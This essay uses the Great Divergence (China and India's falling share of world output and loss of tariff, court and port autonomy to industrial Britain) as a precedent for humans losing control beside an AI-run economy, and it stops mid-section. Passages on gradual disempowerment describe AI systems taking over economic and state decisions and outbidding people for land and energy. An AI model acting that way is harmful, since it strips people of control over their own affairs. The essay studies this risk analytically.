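# The Great Divergence as a precedent for a slow human economy beside a fast AI economy

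## What is the precedent, and what is it supposed to show?

In the Great Divergence, north-western Europe and its settler offshoots in North America and Australasia became much richer and more powerful than the rest of the world. Most of the gap opened in the nineteenth century. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, reports that in 1800 most countries were poor, life expectancy was below 40, literacy rarely passed 12%, and incomes hardly differed between regions. By 1900 a handful of industrial countries produced about 45% of the world's output, according to *Share of the World’s GDP, 1CE*, a reference page on economic geography.

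China and India's joint share of world output fell from about half around 1820 to about a tenth by 1950, yet neither country produced less at the end than at the start. Both also lost autonomy, meaning a society's control over its own taxes, tariffs, courts, armed forces and laws. China lost part of its autonomy by treaty, and India lost almost all of its autonomy by conquest. Their history is therefore a possible precedent for the fear that people could keep their own economy going alongside advanced AI, lose nothing materially, and still end up under the control of a much faster economy run by machines.

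### The episode in dates

The Qing dynasty took Beijing in 1644 and governed China until 1912. Under its rule the population and the economy grew greatly, taxes stayed low, and output per worker rose little. European merchants bought Chinese silk, tea and porcelain, largely with silver. In India the Mughal emperors ruled most of the subcontinent until the early eighteenth century, when their provinces began to break away from central control. Bengal, one of the richest provinces, sold cotton cloth to much of the world.

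Britain's East India Company, a chartered trading firm with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. Over the following decades it extended its rule to most of the subcontinent. After a large rebellion in 1857, the British Crown took over from the Company and governed India until 1947.

Britain industrialised over the same period. Inventors mechanised cotton spinning from the 1760s, James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and railways spread from the 1830s. When Britain went to war with China in 1839, over opium and the terms of trade, it could send armed steamships up Chinese rivers. The Treaty of Nanjing ended the war in 1842. It was the first of a series of treaties in which China gave up control of its tariffs and the right to try foreigners on its soil. Britain and the United States kept their legal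 privileges there until 1943.

Historians disagree about why north-western Europe grew faster. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) popularised the name, compared Britain with the Yangtze Delta, the most developed part of China. He attributed the difference to accessible coal and to colonies in the Americas, which supplied food and fibre that Britain would otherwise have needed land at home to produce. Robert Allen argues that because labour in Britain was expensive and coal was cheap, labour-saving machines paid for themselves there when they would not have done so elsewhere. Joel Mokyr stresses a culture of useful knowledge that brought science into workshops. Others give more weight to institutions, arguing that without them the coal would not have been mined. Scholars also disagree about when the divergence began, with some placing it around 1700 or earlier and others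 after 1750 or even 1800.

### What the economic terms mean

*Gross Domestic Product*, Callen's primer for the International Monetary Fund, defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the money value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a given period. Final goods are those bought by their last user, so the flour in a loaf of bread is counted only as part of the loaf. GDP excludes unpaid work, such as baking bread for one's own family. This exclusion matters for estimates of GDP in 1820, when most Chinese and Indian families were farmers who ate and wore much of what they made. No statistical office measured output then, so historians have to reconstruct it from evidence such as harvests, wages and population.

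Real GDP is GDP corrected for inflation. Output per person is GDP divided by population. It is a rough guide to how well off people are, while total GDP indicates the size of the economy. A country whose people are poor can still have a huge economy if its population is large enough. Neither figure measures how much a government can collect and spend.

Comparing countries is also difficult because prices differ. In an example from Our World in Data's *What are international dollars?* (2025), a coffee that costs $5 in the United States may cost about $1 in India. Statisticians therefore use price-adjusted dollars, also called international dollars, which are meant to buy the same goods everywhere. India's output per person in 2023 was $2,548 at market exchange rates and $9,160 in price-adjusted dollars. The average American was therefore 29 times richer than the average Indian by the first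 measure and eight times richer by the second.

Shares of world output below are in price-adjusted dollars unless stated otherwise. These dollars are the right unit for living standards but a worse guide to power, because a government that has to buy rifles or steamships abroad pays at something like ordinary exchange rates. Our World in Data recommends ordinary exchange rates for comparing trade and investment flows. An economy that is large in price-adjusted dollars may be able to buy rather little from foreigners.

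A country's share of world output is its GDP as a percentage of everyone's. The share can fall while output stays level or even rises, and simple arithmetic shows how fast. Take two economies and let r be the size of the faster one at the start, as a multiple of the slower one. If g is the gap between their yearly growth rates and t the number of years, the slower economy's share of their combined output is

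share = 1 / (1 + r × e^(g × t))

If two economies start at equal size (r = 1) and their growth rates differ by 2 percentage points a year, the slower one's share of their combined output falls from half to about 12% in a century. With a gap of 20 points, the same fall takes ten years. This is relative decline, and the slower economy's own output need not fall. It is compatible with absolute stasis, in which total output, or output per person, neither grows much nor collapses over a long period.

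### The argument, premise by premise

Several recent works apply the Great Divergence to AI, mostly to compare countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI will pull leading countries away from the rest as steam and factories did. It mostly sets aside artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do every intellectual task a person can. The UN Development Programme warns of a similar split between nations. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) goes further and considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the others through economic growth alone.

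This version instead draws the line between people and machines. Suppose AI systems come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions in one part of the economy (the AI-run economy), while people still do both in another part (the human-run economy), which law, subsidy or custom preserves. The argument from the precedent is then as follows.

1. A protected economy need not shrink. It can keep its output, in total or per person, for generations.
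2. A much faster-growing neighbour nevertheless makes it a small part of the whole.
3. A small part of the whole has little bargaining power.
4. A society with little bargaining power sooner or later loses its autonomy.
5. A human-run economy beside an AI-run one would stand where China and India stood beside industrial Britain.

If all five hold, people could keep their incomes and still lose control of their laws, so a promise that nobody will become poorer would not protect them.

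If output in China or India fell substantially as their shares of world output fell, that would weaken the claim that a protected economy need not shrink. The precedent would then be one of damage, and it would no longer support the more surprising lesson that stasis is dangerous in itself. The word "protected" also fits these two economies poorly. For much of the period, their tariffs were set by treaty or by a foreign ruler, so they had almost no means of sheltering their own producers. If their output held up anyway, that is mildly encouraging for a human-run economy with real protection.

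An economy's share of world output shrinks when other economies grow faster, but only for as long as the gap in growth rates lasts. Rapid technological diffusion, the spread of techniques from the economy that developed them to others that copy or buy them, would be evidence against a lasting gap, and there are plenty of recent examples. EAC-PM's *The World in PPP* (2026), an analysis by the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, puts China at 4% of world output in 1992 and about one-fifth now, with India at 8.5%. Forethought treats diffusion as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest, and concludes that the leader would probably have to make a concerted effort to prevent copying. It is less clear that diffusion would help a human-run economy, because one that copied the AI-run economy's main technique, replacing people with AI, would stop being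 human-run.

The claim that a small share of world output means weak bargaining power looks like the shakiest part of the argument. China is a counterexample in both directions. It was still one of the largest economies in the world, quite possibly the largest, when it accepted the unfavourable terms of the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842. In 1992 it produced only 4% of world output, but it had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, and no foreign power could dictate its tariffs. The order of events in India is also a problem for the claim, because the East India Company took over Bengal's taxes before steam power had done much for British output. If India lost its autonomy before its share fell, the falling share cannot have caused the loss, and one would have to look at ships, armies, public revenue and political unity instead.

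A society might also keep its autonomy despite weak bargaining power. Most members of the United Nations each produce well under 1% of world output, yet they run their own courts. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, yet the Union still sets its own tariffs. These examples are weaker evidence than they may seem, because European countries remained rich per person, many of them are protected by an alliance with the United States, and 14% is not a tiny share. Small states today also benefit from a norm against conquest that restrained hardly anyone in 1842. Slower-growing states that kept their independence in the nineteenth century would be better evidence, because they did so without that norm.

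Nobody yet knows enough about an AI-run economy to say whether a human-run economy beside it would be in the position of China or India. Britain was a separate state with its own government and navy, and its merchants wanted tea, cotton, customers and tax revenue from China and India. An AI-run economy might have no army of its own and might need little from people beyond land and energy. People might own it, or vote for the government that taxes it, in which case the two economies would be more like two sectors of one country than two countries. Good evidence that ownership or votes would continue to give people control over the AI-run economy would weaken the analogy. It would not show that people were safe, since they could lose control in other ways.

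### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most developed account of one of those other ways. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends, and people can gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power.

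They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power in absolute terms but lose influence over the economy as AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. Labour's share of GDP drifts towards zero, and people live, perhaps comfortably, on investments, redistribution or a basic income. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets may stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive.

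Kulveit and colleagues apply the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment to the state. In the relative case, elections continue but mean less because AI systems draft and carry out the laws. In the absolute case, citizens live under rules they cannot understand and a government that does not need them.

China and India do not fit neatly into either relative or absolute disempowerment. Their stable output and falling share of world output resemble relative disempowerment in the economy. But Indians after 1858 lived under a government they had not chosen and for a long time could not vote out, which is closer to absolute disempowerment in politics. The famines of the British period, which killed millions, are a reason for caution about calling even the economic disempowerment relative. A society can evidently be disempowered to different degrees in different domains, and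 the argument from the precedent depends on incomes holding steady while control is lost.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, does not mention the Great Divergence, China or India. Its examples include "rentier" states, which live off oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens, and the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some respects more productive than ever but are marginal within modern states. The second example illustrates life after a loss of autonomy, but it is not evidence of how the loss came about.

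They also cite Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which uses the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution as its precedent. English landowners began with most of the wealth and a legal system that favoured them, but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is probably a closer parallel than Qing China for people who hope to keep control by owning shares in the AI-run economy, since no foreign navy was involved. It is also a gentler one, because an aristocrat could lose influence and still live very well.

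The mechanism also differs, because China and India faced an outside power that used force, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* the loss mostly comes from within, as a society's own firms and ministries stop needing its people. The paper comes closest to the Chinese and Indian cases in a remark about countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their institutions answerable to people. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then belong to the states whose populations had the least control, and they conclude that limits on AI need international coordination to work. They do not consider what those states might do to the countries that abstained.

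## How far did China and India fall behind, and did their own output hold up?

Most figures for the size of the Chinese and Indian economies in the nineteenth century go back to Angus Maddison, a British economist who spent decades collecting estimates of output and population from around the world. Where he found none, he made his own, and he converted the output figures into price-adjusted 1990 dollars. The table below comes from *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, part of his 2003 volume of historical statistics. The rows for India at constant borders adjust his 1950 figures, for a reason explained below the table.

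| Measure | Economy | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output ($ billion) | China | 229 | 190 | 241 | 240 |
| | India | 111 | 135 | 204 | 222 |
| | India, constant borders | 111 | 135 | 204 | 270 |
| | Britain | 36 | 100 | 225 | 348 |
| | World | 695 | 1,113 | 2,732 | 5,330 |
| Population (million) | China | 381 | 358 | 437 | 547 |
| | India | 209 | 253 | 304 | 359 |
| | India, constant borders | 209 | 253 | 304 | 430 |
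| | Britain | 21 | 31 | 46 | 50 |
| | World | 1,042 | 1,272 | 1,791 | 2,524 |
| Output per person ($) | China | 600 | 530 | 552 | 439 |
| | India | 533 | 533 | 673 | 619 |
| | India, constant borders | 533 | 533 | 673 | 628 |
| | Britain | 1,706 | 3,190 | 4,921 | 6,939 |
| | World | 667 | 875 | 1,525 | 2,111 |
| Share of world output (%) | China | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| | India | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
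| | India, constant borders | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| | Britain | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

Maddison's figures for India include what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh in 1820, 1870 and 1913 but not in 1950, which makes India's fall look worse than it was. Maddison (2001), in *The World Economy*, puts 1946 output at $258 billion for undivided India and $213 billion for the territory of modern India. Raising the 1950 figure in the same proportion gives about $270 billion, or 5.1% of world output instead of 4.2%. Maddison assumed that Pakistan and Bangladesh together had the same output per person as India in 1950, which would give $266 billion, a difference too small to matter here.

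With that correction, China and India together produced 48.9% of world output in 1820 and 9.6% in 1950. Without it, the 1950 figure would be 8.7%.

### Which output stood still?

Two of the four series for China and India were roughly static in absolute terms. China's total output was only 5% higher in 1950 than in 1820. India's output per person rose by about a sixth over the same 130 years, or little more than 0.1% a year, which is too slow to notice in a lifetime.

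Between 1820 and 1950, China's population grew by 44% while its total output hardly changed, so output per person fell by 27%. India's total output rose to 2.4 times its 1820 level, mainly because its population doubled. The claim that neither country produced less at the end than at the start is therefore true of total output, but for output per person it is true only of India. The average Chinese person was substantially poorer in 1950 than in 1820, and a government could have let this happen while keeping a promise to hold total output steady.

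Britain's output per person quadrupled between 1820 and 1950, rising from 2.8 times China's to nearly 16 times. But its total output was only about a sixth of China's in 1820 and about half in 1870, and was still slightly smaller in 1913. Britain passed India in total output only between 1870 and 1913. Its economy was therefore smaller than either country's during the decades when it conquered India and imposed treaties on China, at least in price-adjusted dollars.

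Starting in 1820 also affects how each country's decline looks, because that year is close to a peak for China's share of world output and well past the peak for India's. In Maddison's estimates, China's share rose from 22.3% in 1700 to 32.9% in 1820 because its population almost tripled, while India's fell from 24.4% to 16.0%. Their combined share was about the same in both years.

### What the long averages hide

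The Taiping rebellion, a civil war between the Qing dynasty and a religious movement, killed tens of millions of people between 1850 and 1864. In Maddison's table, China's output fell by 17% and its population by 6% between 1820 and 1870. The fall during the war itself must have been steeper, since the population was still growing in the decades before it. By 1913, output had recovered to a little above its 1820 level.

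China's second bad period came after 1913. Total output in 1950 was almost the same as in 1913, but the country had 110 million more people, so output per person had dropped by a fifth. These years included warlord rule, the Japanese invasion and a civil war that ended in 1949. In 1913, seven decades after the Treaty of Nanjing, output per person was only 8% below its 1820 level, so most of China's long-run loss in output per person dates from the twentieth century.

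India's famines are even harder to find in the figures. The famine of 1876–78 killed several million people, but it falls between the estimates for 1870 and 1900. In Maddison's annual series, which starts in 1900, total output fell by 13% in 1918, when the monsoon failed and influenza killed more than ten million Indians. Output had nearly recovered a year later. Population recovered more slowly, growing by less than 1% between 1911 and 1920.

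Annual figures can also fail to show mass death. In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed some two to three million people, yet India's total output that year was the highest in the series for undivided India, and output per person rose from $687 to $706. Output per person is an average over nearly 400 million people, so it does not show who could afford rice.

### How a share shrinks while output holds

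The arithmetic behind relative decline is short. Let S be the output of the slower economy, growing at a yearly rate a, and F the output of the faster one, growing at b. After t years their outputs are S₀ × e^(a × t) and F₀ × e^(b × t), where S₀ and F₀ are the starting values. Dividing the first by the second gives

S / F = (S₀ / F₀) × e^(−(b − a) × t)

The ratio of slow to fast output is thus multiplied by e^(−gt), where g = b − a is the gap between the growth rates and t is the number of years. Only the gap affects this factor, so it is the same whether the slower economy stagnates beside one growing at 2% or grows at 3% beside one growing at 5%. Dividing the ratio by one plus itself gives the slower economy's share of combined output, which is the share formula introduced earlier, with r = F₀ / S₀.

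For the period from 1820 to 1950, China and India together serve as the slow economy and the rest of the world as the fast one. In 1820 China and India produced $340 billion and the rest of the world $355 billion, a ratio of 0.957. In 1950, with India at constant borders, they produced $510 billion and the rest of the world $4,820 billion, a ratio of 0.106. The ratio shrank by a factor of 9.05, which has a natural logarithm of 2.20. Dividing that by 130 years shows that the rest of the world grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster.

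Output grew by 0.3% a year in China and India and by 2.0% a year elsewhere. Both rates are modest by modern standards, but over 130 years the lower rate multiplies output by 1.5 and the higher rate by 13.6. At these rates, the ratio of China and India's output to output elsewhere halves about every 41 years.

The gap in annual growth rates was also steady, staying between 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points in all three periods from 1820 to 1950. Between 1820 and 1870, the combined output of China and India shrank by about 0.1% a year while output in the rest of the world grew by 1.6%. Between 1870 and 1913, growth rose to 0.7% in China and India and 2.5% elsewhere. Between 1913 and 1950, it slowed to 0.4% and 2.0%. China and India grew fastest in the middle period, but this did not slow the fall in their share of world output because the rest of the world sped up too.

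China's own poor performance mattered a lot to Chinese people, but it explains very little of the fall in China's share of world output. If output per person had stayed at $600 until 1950, with the same population, China would have produced $328 billion, or about 6% of world output instead of 4.5%. To keep their combined share at about half, China and India would have had to increase their output more than thirteenfold, as the rest of the world did.

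Britain did more than any other country to take away the autonomy of China and India, but its growth accounted for only a small part of the fall in their share of world output. Between 1820 and 1950, the United States contributed almost a third of the growth outside China and India, and Britain about 7%. Britain's share of world output peaked at around 9% in the second half of the nineteenth century, then declined because the United States, Germany and others were growing faster.

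### How solid are the figures?

Maddison had good price comparisons between countries only for recent decades, so he estimated each country's output in 1990 in comparable dollars and worked backwards using what was known about its growth. If his growth rate for a country was wrong by 0.2 percentage points a year, his figure for 1820 would be wrong by about 40%, because the error compounds over 170 years. The method also applies the relative prices of 1990 to people in earlier periods, who spent their money on quite different things.

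Newer price comparisons help only a little. In a chapter for the OECD, Bolt describes the 2011 price comparisons as arguably better than those of 1990, but they still use modern prices. Researchers would like to compare nineteenth-century prices instead. The Economic History Society's *Asia's 'little divergence' in the twentieth century* points out that few such comparisons exist for Asian countries, so the 2018 revision of Maddison's database kept many of the original's weaknesses.

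The Dutch economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden independently estimated that Java's output per person in the 1820s was about a third of the Dutch level. He judged Maddison's relative figures to be broadly right, as Maddison reported in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*. Evidence on wages, diet, height and life expectancy, however, indicated a narrower gap.

More seriously, some of the flat lines in Maddison's data are assumptions. He gives China an output per person of exactly $600 in 1300, 1400, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. For India, he had no independent figure for 1820 and assumed that output per person was the same as in 1870. His data therefore can't show whether India's output per person changed over those fifty years, when the East India Company completed its conquest and British cloth flooded the market.

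Since then, historians have tried to replace these assumptions with evidence from the time. Broadberry (2020) surveys the results in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*. Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated China's output in farming, industry and services for each decade from the Northern Song dynasty (which began in 960) onward, with gaps where one dynasty replaced another. Output per person was about $1,000 at the start of the second millennium, when China was among the richest countries in the world. It fell under the Qing, as the population grew faster than the area of farmland, and was about $600 by the 1820s.

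Broadberry, Guan and Li's new estimate of China's output per person in the 1820s matches Maddison's, but he has it flat for the previous five centuries, while they have a long decline that was well under way before any British warship arrived. This weakens the idea that Qing China was a stable economy overtaken by a dynamic one. Total output was rising while output per person fell, and neither trend had much to do with foreigners.

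Sources for India are thinner. Broadberry, Bishnupriya Gupta and Johann Custodis relied mostly on records of the European trading companies and the British administration, together with a detailed description of the Mughal empire from 1595. They produced estimates at fifty-year intervals from 1600 to 1800 and for every decade after that. Nobody recorded India's total harvest in 1650, so they inferred farm output from demand. The general method starts from the number of people and asks how much food each would have bought, given incomes and prices:

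ln c = α₀ + α₁ × ln(price of food) + α₂ × ln(price of other goods) + β × ln(income)

Here c is food consumption per person, and prices and income are in real terms. α₁, α₂ and β are elasticities, the percentage change in consumption when each price or income rises by 1%. Robert Allen, who developed this version for Europe, used −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, so a 10% fall in income reduces food consumption by about 5%. Historians who use the method usually estimate output outside farming from the size of the urban population.

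Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta found that India's output per person was over 60% of Britain's in 1600 and under 15% in 1871. Indian output per person fell during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, then roughly stabilised in the nineteenth. Maddison's figures imply fairly similar gaps, with India at 56% of Britain's level in 1600 and 17% in 1870. But he attributed almost all of the widening to British growth, while in the newer estimates part of it came from Indian decline.

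The demand method is weak because it usually relies on wages to estimate income. If the surviving wage records come from a few unrepresentative towns, the output estimate will be wrong too. Even in England, where the records are far better, real wages and output per person diverged considerably between 1700 and 1820, mainly because people worked more days a year. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta checked their farm estimates against separate calculations of crop areas and yields, but only for two years.

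Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien of the London School of Economics argue that the surviving Chinese records cannot support comparisons of this kind, because Qing officials counted land and people to tax them and few Chinese families lived mainly on wages. Van Zanden and Debin Ma defended Maddison's approach in a reply. Peter Solar pointed out errors in the series by Broadberry, Guan and Li, who published a restated version in 2021.

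Deng and O'Brien seem right that a 10% difference between two estimates for Qing China shouldn't be given much weight. But the figures can still answer questions that need less accuracy. Broadberry describes a grading system in which a "rough" estimate may be out by 15% to 25% and a "conjecture" by more. If Maddison's figures for Chinese and Indian output in 1820 were a full 25% too high or too low, the two countries' combined share of world output would have been 42% or 54% instead of 49%. Either way, it later fell to about 10%, so the relative decline is beyond serious doubt.

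It is much less certain that output per person stood still. In Maddison's figures, China's fell by 8% between 1820 and 1913, but that is well within the margin of error for a rough estimate, and it may have risen. The 27% fall between 1820 and 1950 is only just outside that margin. India's rise of 16% to 18% over the same period depends on a starting figure that Maddison assumed. The data are good enough to rule out a collapse in either country on the scale of Britain's rise, but not to establish whether ordinary people were somewhat better or worse off than their great-grandparents.

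### When did the gap open?

Pomeranz originally argued that the richest parts of China were level with the richest parts of Europe until about 1800. Maddison concluded that western Europe drew level with China as a whole in the fourteenth century and had twice its output per person by 1820. Much of their disagreement came from comparing different places. China had 160 million people in 1600, when France had 18.5 million and the Netherlands 1.5 million, so comparing the Netherlands with all of China is a bit like comparing it with all of Europe, including the poor parts.

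Maddison accepted that the lower Yangzi was richer than the rest of China but still thought that Pomeranz had exaggerated. He noted that 10.6% of people in western Europe lived in towns of more than 10,000 in 1800, compared with 3.8% in China. He also found that Pomeranz had mistakenly compared Chinese life expectancy at age one with English life expectancy at birth. Because 17% of English infants died in their first year, English life expectancy was about seven years higher at age one than at birth. Maddison's own estimate for the lower Yangzi was about $870 per person in 1750, compared with more than $1,400 in Britain. His estimate was no more secure, because he derived it from the region's land tax revenue, which is a weak guide to income.

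*Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) uses better evidence that now exists for the Yangzi Delta. Runzhuo Zhai reconstructed the delta's output from local sources such as gazetteers, the descriptive records kept by Chinese counties and prefectures. The delta had about 20 million people in 1600, roughly as many as France. Its output per person stayed broadly level with that of Britain and the Netherlands until the late seventeenth century, although the Dutch were ahead for a time. Britain overtook it around 1700. The delta's output per person then went into a long decline as its population grew faster than its farmland, and during the eighteenth century it fell below even that of Italy, which had by then lost its lead in Europe.

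A separate study by Bozhong Li and van Zanden estimates that by the 1820s the delta's output per person was about half that of the Netherlands. Pomeranz has since accepted that his original claims were too strong and that the divergence dates to the eighteenth century. The remaining disagreement is fairly small for this debate. Around 1700 looks like the best current estimate of when the leading regions diverged, though the gap in total output and most of the gap in output per person opened later.

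Broadberry and Zhai also try to explain the divergence by growth accounting. This method separates the growth due to more labour, land, capital and education from a remainder, called total factor productivity, which they treat as a broad measure of innovation. The remainder accounted for almost all of Britain's growth in output per person from the 1690s to the 1830s, but in China it was mostly negative under the Ming and Qing. The Chinese estimate is shaky because it lacks direct evidence on capital and education. Broadberry and Zhai assume that China's capital stock grew in line with its output, and they use the number of book titles as a stand-in for education. An error in either assumption also distorts the remainder.

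Their account of how north-western Europe pulled ahead is more persuasive. Bad periods there became rarer and milder, so each gain survived, while growth during good periods was no faster than before and, if anything, slower. The economies of China and India shrank more often and more severely from the eighteenth century. A flat long-run average can therefore result from repeated gains and losses, and a society with such an average may be less secure than the word "stasis" implies.

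### Manufacturing

China's and India's shares of world manufacturing fell much further than their shares of total output, which includes food, according to estimates that the economic historian Paul Bairoch published in 1982. He put China's share of manufacturing at about a third in 1750 and under 4% in 1913. India's share, including Pakistan, fell from about a quarter to under 2%. Britain's rose from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880, then fell as other industrial countries gained share. These figures include handicrafts such as hand-woven cloth, which is why the Asian shares start so high.

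Bairoch estimated that manufacturing output per person fell by more than half in both China and India between 1750 and 1913, so their industrial decline was absolute as well as relative. Historians disagree about how much of India's loss was due to British machines and how much to British rule or to earlier troubles. If Bairoch was even roughly right, work shifted from industry to farming while total output held steady.

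Bairoch's manufacturing figures deserve more suspicion than Maddison's figures. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison complained that Bairoch's source notes were often cryptic, cited unpublished "personal estimates", and were thinnest for Asia and Latin America. He was criticising Bairoch's income estimates, which put China level with western Europe in 1800, but the manufacturing estimates also lack good data, since nobody had a census of Chinese weavers in 1750. The direction of change in manufacturing is credible because British factory output grew enormously and Indian cloth lost most of its export markets. The widely repeated percentages are much less certain than their decimal places imply.

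## How did China lose control of its tariffs, courts and ports?

China lost control of its tariffs, courts and ports by signing treaties after military defeats, mainly in 1842–43, 1858–60, 1895 and 1901. Historians call these unequal treaties because China signed them under threat or after defeat and took on nearly all the obligations. They led to subordination, meaning the loss of some or all of a society's autonomy to an outside power. China's subordination took sixty years and was never complete.

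### The Canton system

Before the first of these treaties, China controlled Western trade tightly. Between 1757 and 1842, Western ships could trade only at Canton (now Guangzhou), in the far south. *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800-1950* (Keller and Shiue, 2020) describes the rules. Foreigners had to deal with the Cohong, a guild of merchants appointed by the state to handle European trade. Its members paid the duties on foreign cargoes and answered for the conduct of foreign crews. The customs superintendent, known as the Hoppo, sent the money directly to the imperial household. Foreign traders lived and stored their goods in "factories", buildings on the waterfront outside the city. They had to leave for Macau when the four-month trading season ended, and they could not approach Qing officials directly.

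Keller and Shiue think recent research has largely overturned historians' older view of Qing China as closed. Chinese merchants traded regularly with Japan and South-East Asia. The Canton system let the state supervise Westerners and gave the emperor an income. It did little to protect Chinese producers, who hardly needed protection at the time. In the 1830s the British trading house Jardine, Matheson & Co. still reported that Chinese cotton cloth was better and cheaper than cloth from Manchester.

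British traders wanted more ports, lower and more predictable charges, and direct access to officials. In 1793 Lord Macartney, Britain's first envoy to China, asked the Qianlong emperor for additional ports, a warehouse in Beijing, places for merchants to live on an island and inside Canton, lower duties on goods and ships, and freedom to spread Christianity. Qianlong refused. He had little to gain from the changes and no obvious reason to fear Britain. He already owned clocks and mechanical globes at least as fine as those Macartney had brought, which counts against the common explanation that he was indifferent to Western things. Half a century later, Britain obtained much of what Macartney had requested by force.

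### Opium and the first war

Britain bought large amounts of Chinese tea but had trouble finding anything to sell in return. Opium solved this problem. The East India Company controlled opium production in Bengal and auctioned the drug to private traders, who smuggled it into China, where it was illegal. According to Keller and Shiue, opium imports from India rose from 140,000 pounds in 1773 to about ten times as much by the early 1820s. Chinese merchants and officials took part in the trade, and many officials smoked opium themselves. Silver began to leave China, partly to pay for opium. This hurt ordinary taxpayers, who earned copper coins but owed their taxes in silver.

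The Daoguang emperor's advisers disagreed about whether to legalise and tax opium or suppress it. He chose suppression, and in 1839 he sent the official Lin Zexu to Canton. Lin confined the foreign traders to their trading quarters until Charles Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, surrendered more than 20,000 chests of opium, which Lin then destroyed. Elliot had promised the traders that the British government would cover their losses. His promise turned the smugglers' losses into a British government claim against China, and Britain sent an expedition to make China pay. In the House of Commons, a motion against the government's handling of the dispute failed by only nine votes.

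About 19,000 British and Indian troops faced more than 200,000 Qing soldiers. But the Qing had to defend a long coast, and the British could choose where to land. Keller and Shiue credit the steam engine with deciding the war. Most British warships still depended on sail, but steamers could tow them upriver and fight in shallow water. In the summer of 1842 the fleet went up the Yangtze and captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. The canal carried grain to Beijing, and the court made peace within weeks.

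### What each treaty removed

In the Treaty of Nanjing (August 1842), China opened Canton, Xiamen, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai to British trade, abolished the Cohong's monopoly and ceded Hong Kong Island. The treaty left opium illegal. China also promised to pay 21 million silver dollars. According to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site, 6 million was for the confiscated opium, 3 million for unpaid debts and 12 million for Britain's war costs.

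In Article X of the Treaty of Nanjing, the emperor agreed only to establish a "fair and regular Tariff" at the five ports (USC US-China Institute, *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*). The article set no rate for this tariff, though accounts of the treaty often include the 5% tariff among its terms. It also capped the further tax that China could charge on British goods travelling inland, but the negotiators left the percentage blank.

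Britain and China settled the details in 1843. A schedule set most duties at around 5% of the goods' value, and new trade regulations made British consuls responsible for trying British subjects in China. This began extraterritoriality, the right of foreigners to be tried by their own country's courts while living abroad. A British sailor who robbed a shopkeeper in Shanghai would appear before the British consul, who often had no legal training. In October the Treaty of the Bogue confirmed these arrangements and added a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled Britain to any privilege that China gave to another country.

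Keller and Shiue write that the Qing court saw the Treaty of Nanjing as a small concession that it could reverse later. Letting foreigners police themselves also saved officials trouble. The tariff probably seemed a small sacrifice too, because China's official duties had been low before the war, and foreign merchants had complained more about the irregular fees charged on top of them. But China gave up the power to raise its tariff later, when its producers needed protection.

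Even the 5% rate fell over time, because the schedule set most duties as a fixed amount of silver per unit of goods. If a duty starts at 5% of the price and the price rises by two-thirds, the same duty is only 3% of the new price. Keller and Shiue report that the effective rate was often around 3% or less.

In the 1850s Britain wanted more ports and an ambassador in Beijing, while the Qing were slow to honour even the existing treaties. In 1856 Chinese officials at Canton arrested the crew of the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned ship with a British registration that had expired. Britain used the incident to begin a second war, and France joined it. Under the Treaty of Tianjin (1858), China agreed to:

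- open about ten more ports and let foreign ships sail up the Yangtze
- let foreigners travel in the interior and missionaries preach there
- accept resident ambassadors in Beijing
- let foreign goods avoid internal taxes in return for one extra payment of 2.5%

A tariff agreement later that year legalised opium. When the Qing resisted ratifying the treaty, British and French troops marched on Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The resulting Convention of Beijing (1860) opened the port of Tianjin, gave Britain part of the Kowloon peninsula opposite Hong Kong, and raised the indemnities to 16 million taels of silver (a tael was about 37 grams), half for each power.

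China's next major loss was to Japan, which defeated it in a war over Korea in 1894–95. In the Treaty of Shimonoseki (1895), China gave up Taiwan and its claim to authority over Korea, opened four more ports and promised to pay 200 million taels, more than twice the central government's annual revenue. It also gave Japanese subjects the legal right to run factories in the treaty ports. China already could not tax imports heavily, and now it could not keep foreign manufacturers out either.

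In 1900 the Boxers, a movement hostile to foreigners and Christianity, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the court's support. Troops from eight countries then occupied the city. In the Boxer Protocol (1901), China agreed to pay 450 million taels, roughly one for every inhabitant, over 39 years at 4% interest. It also had to demolish the forts between Beijing and the sea and accept foreign garrisons along the route.

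### How the most-favoured-nation clause spread concessions

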